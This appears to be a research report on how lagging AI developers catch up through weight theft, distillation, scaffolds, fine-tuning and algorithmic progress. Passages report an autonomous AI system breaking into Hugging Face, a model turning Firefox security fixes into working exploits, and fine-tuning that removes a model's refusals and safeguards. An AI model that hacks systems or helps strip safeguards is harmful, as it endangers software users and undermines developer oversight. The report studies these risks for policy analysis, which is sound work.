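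It's unclear whether defences are keeping up. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But in its August report, Anthropic warned that companies are spreading their models across more data centres, some less secure than others, and that AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature.

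Another of Anthropic's reasons is that better defences against distillation make theft more attractive. A follower that can buy or distil most of what it wants has little reason to risk a major espionage operation. If American companies cut off that access, the follower would fall further behind and gain more from stealing a model. A forecaster who expects a crackdown on distillation to lengthen the lag should therefore also expect a somewhat higher chance of theft.

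### The record so far

The two best-known leaks involved weights that the developers had already given to outsiders. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA models with researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a Mistral model, and press reports described its performance as close to GPT-4's. Nevo and colleagues cite these leaks when they write that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked.

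The leaks mainly expanded who could run the models, from selected researchers and customers to anyone with suitable hardware. The leaks show how hard it is to keep weights private after sharing them, but provide little evidence about how easily someone could break into a laboratory and take weights it had never shared.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. None seems to have become public in 2026 either. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several security lapses, including a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system and the accidental exposure of Claude Code's source code, but no theft of weights.

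The lack of reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Intrusions by states often go unnoticed for years, and national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of never became public. A government that stole a model would want to hide the theft, to avoid diplomatic consequences and to keep the developer from tightening its security. It could use the model internally without publishing a test score.

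Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about such a theft. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 26%. If the chance of the public hearing about a theft were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 4%.

Even if every theft became public, the record would be too short to rule out a fairly high rate. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four years ago. If thefts happened at random, averaging 0.8 a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

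Better disclosure would help only with thefts that companies detect. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defined critical safety incidents to include the unauthorised copying of a model's weights.

Some forecasters expect a public case of weight theft soon. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading laboratory. The forecasters will grade this prediction in 2027. Of their 69 graded predictions since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. But those predictions range from chip companies to video games, so the 48% success rate is a poor guide to the chance of this one.

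The prediction is also narrow, because a theft wouldn't count if humans led it or if it took only part of the weights. An AI-led break-in is at least plausible, since an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, in July 2026. The German broadcaster DW reported that the system involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that its developer had not yet released.

### Why trend lines miss theft

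Most other ways of catching up consist of many small steps. Dozens of companies distil models, improve their algorithms and buy chips, so their successes and failures partly cancel out and a smooth trend can describe their combined progress reasonably well. A theft is a single rare event that could remove a follower's whole lag, as when China steals an American company's model in the scenario *AI 2027*. Extending a trend from years without a known theft implicitly gives a future theft a probability of zero.

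Adjusting the line for the average effect of theft doesn't solve this. Suppose a follower is eight months behind and has a 20% chance of stealing the leader's best model tomorrow. Its expected lag is then 6.4 months, but its actual lag will be either eight months or zero. A government that plans for a 6.4-month lag will probably have a little time to spare, but has a 20% chance of having no time to prepare.

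Theft would look more like a trend if it became routine. If a follower moved at the leader's pace and stole a new model every eight months, its lag would rise from zero to eight months between thefts and average four. Banerjee suspects that a thief might get only one chance, because the laboratories would tighten security afterwards, but wouldn't be surprised if it got many.

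## How much can others add to a finished model?

On narrow tasks, cheap additions to a finished model can improve it as much as several times more training compute would have. The gains are largest where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and hacking. Outsiders can make many of these additions, but the leading laboratories can apply the same methods to better models.

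A model's weights don't change after release unless someone trains it further. But its abilities also depend on its instructions and tools, how many attempts it gets, and who picks out the good ones. A model that fails a task the week it is released may succeed a year later if someone sets it up better.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Each kind of enhancement helps on some tests more than others, so raw scores don't show which is worth most. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert improvements into training compute. Take a model trained with compute C, and add an enhancement that raises its score. If an ordinary model would have needed compute C′ to reach the higher score, then

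compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools, using about 0.1% of the compute of the original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of mathematics, facts and dates, so C′/C is more than 20 on those tests. On question answering, it beat a larger model trained with only seven times its compute, so the gain there is known only to be more than seven.

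This doesn't make Toolformer as good as GPT-3 overall. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, whereas more training compute improves it at almost everything.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some enhancements made each answer far more expensive.

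| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, keeps notes and learns from mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
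| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

The researchers took scores from other people's papers instead of running their own experiments. Those scores often allowed only a lower bound, and the researchers don't have much confidence in any single figure. Readers also can't simply multiply the gains together, because two methods may fix the same mistakes. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to build a forecast on the survey and warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

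The survey is now partly out of date because developers have built some of these methods into their models. Users once had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but it became the basis of reasoning models such as o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts o1's gain over GPT-4o at about 9 on graduate-level science questions. Across several pairs of models and tests, the estimates range from 1 to 100 and centre on about 10. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The comparison also combines the effects of better training and longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with its extended reasoning switched on. Better training and longer answers seem to have contributed about equally to the gain.

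Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, including tests of writing fiction and guessing where someone took a photo.

Developers also have more reason to spend on this stage than they did in 2023. Until late 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in their initial training as they did afterwards. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives rough figures of $200 million for GPT-4.5's initial training and $2 million for the rest, and estimates that the new methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training. An outsider who enhances a model today therefore starts from one its developer has already enhanced.

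### Fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. This usually takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the training software stores extra numbers for each weight. Low-rank fine-tuning is much lighter. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, with d rows and k columns, the corrected grid is

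W′ = W + B · A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the user chooses. A grid with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million weights, but at rank 32 the correction has only 262,144 numbers to learn, or 1.6% as many. That is often enough to teach a model a narrow skill, though less suitable for a large body of new knowledge.

Either method can train the model on worked examples, including a stronger model's outputs, or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning on a narrow task, the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Someone has to write the scoring program, but not the solutions. Anyone with the weights can also train away a model's safeguards.

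Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an example of how much further training can add to a model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Among the models Z.ai tested, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Different testers scored the two GLM models, but a slightly different setup is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

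Z.ai is not a small team, though, and it knows its own base model better than anyone else. If Anthropic's account is right, it also had help from an American laboratory's model. GLM-5.3 is better evidence of what a well-equipped company could do with downloaded weights than of what a typical user could do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI found much smaller gains when it tried to make its own open-weight model dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how capable a skilled attacker could make the model in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on further training but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

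The biology version improved substantially, partly because it answered questions it had refused before. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. After training on 264 practice challenges, the hacking version improved on professional-level challenges by no more than the margin of error. Without hints, every model scored zero on simulated networks.

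Wallace and colleagues found that the hacking version failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. The model had already had a lot of training in working on its own, and a few hundred hacking exercises did little to improve this skill.

This may explain why Z.ai had more success a year later. It titled its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which implies that much of the hacking skill came from broader training in programming. GLM-5.3 also started from a newer base model. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these causes.

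OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold, which helped justify the release. OpenAI plainly wanted to release the model, but Wallace and colleagues are unusually open about their study's weaknesses. The training sets were small and the scaffolds simple. Because they didn't give rival open-weight models the same training, they probably underestimated what those models could do.

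### Tools, repeated attempts and checks

A scaffold can improve a model without changing its weights. The simplest kind is a loop in which the model outputs an action, such as a web search or a computer command, receives the result and outputs the next action.

Another simple method is to let the model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

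1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, but someone still has to recognise the right answer. That is easy when a program can test each answer. Otherwise, the user can pick the most common answer, which works only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Wallace and colleagues found that this method did not improve gpt-oss's results in biology. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges.

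A verification loop adds a critic. The model writes a solution, criticises it, and revises it until the critic finds nothing wrong. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. One model plays every part:

1. It writes a proof, then reviews and improves it.
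2. Under separate instructions, it checks the proof line by line and lists critical errors and gaps in the argument.
3. It revises the proof in response to the list, and the check runs again.
4. The program accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

If five independent checks each miss a particular error 30% of the time, all five miss it about 0.2% of the time. But a model tends to repeat its oversights, so the real figure is higher.

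The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest with each of three public models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. All three failed the sixth problem. Without the loop, they scored 32%, 21% and 38%, even though the testing group MathArena had let each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best.

Huang and Yang's early runs included a hint for two of the problems, such as to use induction, but later runs solved both without hints by using more computation. An accepted proof takes at least seven calls to the model. Gemini can use up to 32,768 thinking tokens per call, so seven calls can use up to about 230,000, and failed runs add to the total.

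MathArena also ran the published code on a university contest held after the code came out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop, which would have moved it from 92nd to third place among 434 human contestants. This is the better evidence because Huang and Yang had no part in the test. A similar approach may work in physics. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory paper of the 2025 Physics Olympiad, though the solutions had been public for months by then.

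OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced strong results on the same Mathematical Olympiad with their own systems. Two researchers using public models followed within three months.

### Training a model on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) comb ​ines search with fine-tuning in a method called TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one unsolved problem while the model works on it. The team used gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI had tested five months earlier, with low-rank fine-tuning at rank 32. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts, a program scored them, and training adjusted the weights to favour the best ones.

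Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, but a researcher looking for a new record needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log E[exp(β · R)]

where R is an attempt's score, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best ones. Compare a cautious strategy that always scores 0.6 with a risky one that scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The cautious strategy has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.1. But at β = 10 its J is 6, while the risky strategy's is 7.7, so training favours the risky one.

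The method also chooses which earlier solutions to build on. It gives each one the score

Q + c · P · √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the best result so far from building on that solution, and P is higher for solutions that rank well. T is the total number of expansions so far, n is the number for this solution and its descendants, and c sets how much to explore. The search tries promising solutions more often but eventually tries neglected ones too.

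| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | gpt-oss-120b, best of 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
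| Program for Nvidia's A100 chip (microseconds) | 4,531 | none | 9,220 | 2,198 |

A run cost about $500, or two cents per attempt. On the Erdős problem, repeated attempts alone beat the earlier record, held by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on closed Gemini models. On the chip program, repeated attempts alone produced code half as fast as the best human entry, and further training made it twice as fast as that entry.

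The method did worse than AlphaEvolve on the second inequality and didn't beat the best human entry in another programming competition.

With Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with only eight billion parameters, TTT-Discover beat the first version of AlphaEvolve on both inequalities, though a later version of AlphaEvolve did better on both. So in this narrow field, a small model with the right training could match a system built on much larger ones.

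### Attacks built from security fixes

In the most worrying recent example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks for about $1,000 each. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Such attacks had previously required considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives more detail on the finding.

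The $1,000 covers only the computing for one successful attack. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including experiments and preliminary tests. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and did not succeed, although a better setup or stronger model might have.

Most of the cost was therefore in the preparation. Because software is easy to copy, capabilities can spread to groups that did not bear that cost. Anyone who obtains a good scaffold can run it without paying for the failed experiments that went into building it.

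### Where the gains run out

All the large gains above come from tasks whose answers can be checked in some way. TTT-Discover needs a numerical score for every attempt, and Huang and Yang's loop works because finding a mistake in a proof is often easier than writing one. A business plan or a diplomatic strategy has no comparable check, and its results may take years to appear. Followers will therefore probably catch up sooner in mathematics and programming than in such work. Most benchmarks also use questions with checkable answers, so they may make followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

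The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. They might, because a strong model can plan and correct itself without help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resampled comparisons for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

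*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but Opus gained more from structured scaffolds on these tasks than the two weaker Claude models. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only six points.

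The 28-point figure needs some caution because it leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures lowers it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, and Starace ran all the models with reasoning switched off.

These results are compatible if a poor scaffold lowers scores a lot but good scaffolds perform about equally well. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of scaffold changed success rates by at most eight points, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. So a follower who uses a decent public scaffold probably gets most of the benefit, but may pay for far more tokens than necessary.

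The biggest limit on catching up this way is that leaders can use the same methods. By Pilz and colleagues' rough formula, a fivefold compute-equivalent gain is worth about 15 months to a follower, but only if the leader doesn't get it too. Leaders usually do, and they have more chips to run thousands of attempts.

Outsiders have the advantage of numbers. A leading laboratory has little reason to spend weeks on one inequality or one chip program, while thousands of specialists each have a problem they care about. Some will reach a result before any leading laboratory does, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with their records. On narrow tasks like these, outsiders sometimes have a capability before a leading laboratory first demonstrates it.

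### Why tests at release come out too low

A test at release measures what a model can do with the scaffold, budget and methods the testers had at the time. Starace cites a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with little effort to get the best out of it, and 62.2% with a lot. Someone who saw only the first result would have underestimated the share of these problems the model could solve by about half.

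Testers have limited time, too. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the others. For this reason, METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. Testers also can't use methods that haven't been invented yet.

Evaluators have several ways to allow for what others may add to a finished model. They can imitate a determined user, as Wallace and colleagues did, or project future progress. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated its time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows about 2.6-fold in that period, though METR warned that a breakthrough could still break the trend. METR also asked OpenAI about the model's training and how well the tests had drawn out the model's abilities.

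Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, which means introducing protections before a model reaches the level that seems dangerous. If that level would take 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary training, and enhancements made before the next test might have the same effect as five times the training compute, the protections should start at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the gains vary too much between skills for a single buffer. Hacking probably needs a larger one than persuasive writing, because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

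The right size for the buffer also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. The developer of a closed model can test it again when a new method appears and restrict access if necessary. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its buffer has to cover every enhancement that people find for as long as the model is worth using. That period may be short if better open-weight models keep appearing every few months. But Wallace and colleagues point out that if each release is judged only against the models already available, a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level without any one release seeming to add much.

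## How far do better algorithms make up for less compute?

Better methods can bring a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute to the leader's current level within a year or two, even if the follower buys no more chips. They are unlikely to help it overtake the leader, which can use the same methods with more compute.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate how much of models' improvement is due to extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods, which in practice include better training data.

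One way to estimate this is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Often there are only a few such models, so the result can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

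The other approach is to fit one equation to many models at once. In its simplest form,

performance = F(C · g^t)

where C is training compute, t is the release date in years and g is the yearly gain from better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a more detailed version to models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for fixed performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which makes g a little under 3. Ho has since conceded that the equation wrongly treats every laboratory's methods as equally good at any given date, and that the true rate could be much lower.

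Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6× a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* counts only models that reached a given level with less compute than any earlier model. Its headline figure of 60× depends on subjective weights, and the median across levels is 16×. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60× was too high, but also thought 3× was too low for followers because estimates based on initial training leave out distillation and later training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× a year from the falling cost of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10× a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

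### What a yearly gain is worth

An actor whose compute never grows needs log R / log g years to make up an R-fold shortfall, according to the formula from Pilz and colleagues. Here g is the factor by which better methods raise compute efficiency each year, excluding gains from cheaper hardware.

| Yearly gain | Source | Tenfold shortfall | Hundredfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
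| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 16 | MIRI's median | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues, a tenfold gap in compute grows to about 290-fold in the 2.1 years the actor takes to reach the leader's old level.

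A follower whose compute stays at a tenth of the leader's trails by only about 10 months if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold. The leader's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so it was a tenth of its present level 0.85 years ago (log 10 / log 15). The formula from Pilz and colleagues gave 22 months for the same tenfold gap because it assumes constant spending.

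This probably explains much of why followers trail by so little. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute between American and Chinese companies hasn't changed much over time. If distillation also made a follower's compute three times as effective, the lag would be about five months, which is within the range researchers have measured for the best open-weight models.

### Gains that appear only at scale

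These calculations assume that a new method helps everyone equally, but some methods help more in larger training runs. In a made-up example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a new algorithm has the same effect as doubling the compute in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and as multiplying it by 1,000 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models to measure how much compute algorithmic improvements save. They changed one component at a time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers (the design behind today's language models), cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying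 the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of them must overlap.

They then trained three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. These were a modern transformer, a transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, but the LSTM fell further behind as the runs grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

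Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts designs | 2.6 times |
| Total since 2012 | about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year |

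The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured in logarithms. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. In a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, better algorithms would take about eight years, rather than two, to make up for a tenfold shortfall in compute.

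The experiments were tiny, though. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so any conclusion about 2023's models depends on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might make LSTMs scale better. They didn't test the effect of better data themselves, and they left out reasoning models.

Even if the extrapolation is right, it matters much more for a university group than for DeepSeek, whose R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that ten times as much compute roughly doubles a transformer's advantage over an LSTM, but frontier developers no longer use LSTMs. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, has about the same twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer at every scale, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute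 benefits too.

Better data may help small training runs more than large ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data improved results as much as 12 times the compute would have, while newer designs were equivalent to 3.7 times. They suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for junk, while large ones can absorb almost anything. But the combined gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by only 1.57 a year. At that rate, making up for a tenfold shortfall in compute would take about five years.

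Past methods may have favoured large training runs because the companies developing them were planning such runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that developers short of compute would find methods better suited to small runs.

### Can a laboratory with a tenth of the compute catch up?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that better methods probably can't make up for a gap of that size. Its argument has three main parts.

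Leading laboratories innovate too. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Leaders can afford more experiments, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Laboratories short of compute do have more incentive to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, because a leader loses far more money if a risky idea fails in a huge training run. But Epoch AI doubts that this incentive outweighs the leaders' advantages.

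Leaders also copy their rivals by reading their papers, studying their open models and hiring their staff. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

Researchers often need large training runs to test whether an idea works at scale, so compute limits both how fast a lab can discover methods and how much it gains from them. Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence is limited and doesn't rule out followers closing the gap, especially after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

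DeepSeek and Moonshot are the best evidence on the other side. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the notes that a model keeps about earlier text, which cut the memory they take up by more than 90% compared with the company's previous model. Its GRPO method made reinforcement learning cheaper. Earlier methods usually trained a second model to predict how well each attempt should score. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score r with the group's average:

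advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, and no second model has to be trained.

Moonshot's contribution shows how quickly such advances spread. In late 2024 an independent researcher, Keller Jordan, published Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training. Moonshot adapted it to larger models and reported in early 2025 that Muon needed only about half the compute of the standard method. By then Jordan had joined OpenAI. Moonshot's Kimi K2 combined a version of Muon with DeepSeek's attention design. All these methods were public, so American companies could use them too.

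DeepSeek doesn't look unusually efficient in the broadest comparison of developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the training compute of 809 models to their scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. After allowing for release dates, they estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Microsoft's figure may reflect the measure more than the company's skill, since its small Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data and the calculation leaves out the compute that went into teacher models.

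Mertens and colleagues also found that scale explained 77% of the best model's performance at the start of their period and 88% at the end. However, the compute needed by the smallest models that could reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. So better methods did much more to reduce the compute needed for old capabilities than to improve the best models. The study ends in March 2025, uses a single main benchmark, and probably captures little of the progress in reasoning models.

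### How much compute does a new idea need?

Many important methods took little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. About half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and about half with no more total compute than training GPT-2 took. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be confirmed to work without a full training run. DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3.

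The transformer, the most important algorithmic advance, took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. But a University of Chicago team found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Barnett counted the experiments in the first paper on each method and left out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at scale. Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, but it took far more to learn how well it would work in a model the size of GPT-3. A follower can often skip such large-scale tests because the leaders have already run them.

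The original experiments also require increasing amounts of compute. Among methods that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median new method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what it took to train R1. DeepSeek or Moonshot could pay for that, but a university group probably couldn't. Barnett's list leaves out anything that closed laboratories kept secret, and those methods may have taken more compute to develop.

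### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

A follower could also catch up without matching the leader's compute if extra compute eventually stopped making much difference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They start from a standard scaling law for a model's loss L after training with compute C:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

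However much training compute (C) grows, the loss (L) can't fall below 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable. The paper then compares a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and increases spending about 3.6-fold each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold.

The table follows from their formula. The gap is the difference in loss between the two models.

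| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's budget divided by meek developer's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | over 300,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | over 100 billion | 0.01 |

Nobody could spend that much, so the last row only illustrates how weak the effect of extra spending becomes. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law, and with an older one the gap takes about a decade to peak.

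*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, showed that models with a small gap in loss can still differ greatly in what they can do. On a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, the paper proved that the gap always closes eventually. On a measure without a limit, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. That is extremely slow, since going from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP increases log log C by just 0.7.

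METR's time horizon has no upper limit. If a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A follower with an error rate of 1% can manage 69 steps, while a leader with a rate of 0.1% can manage 693. On a ten-step task, the follower succeeds 90% of the time and the leader 99%. People who want to hand over whole projects will keep paying for the leader's model, though those who only need ten-step tasks will soon stop caring which one they use.

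For many dangers, whether a model can do a fixed task matters more than how it compares with the best models. A model that can help a novice through the hard steps of making a weapon is dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. Similarly, the best chess engines are still improving, but an engine on any cheap phone can already beat the world champion. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to delay a restricted country from reaching dangerous capabilities but not to prevent it, as long as the country's hardware and methods keep improving.

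The evidence that gaps are closing is thin. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

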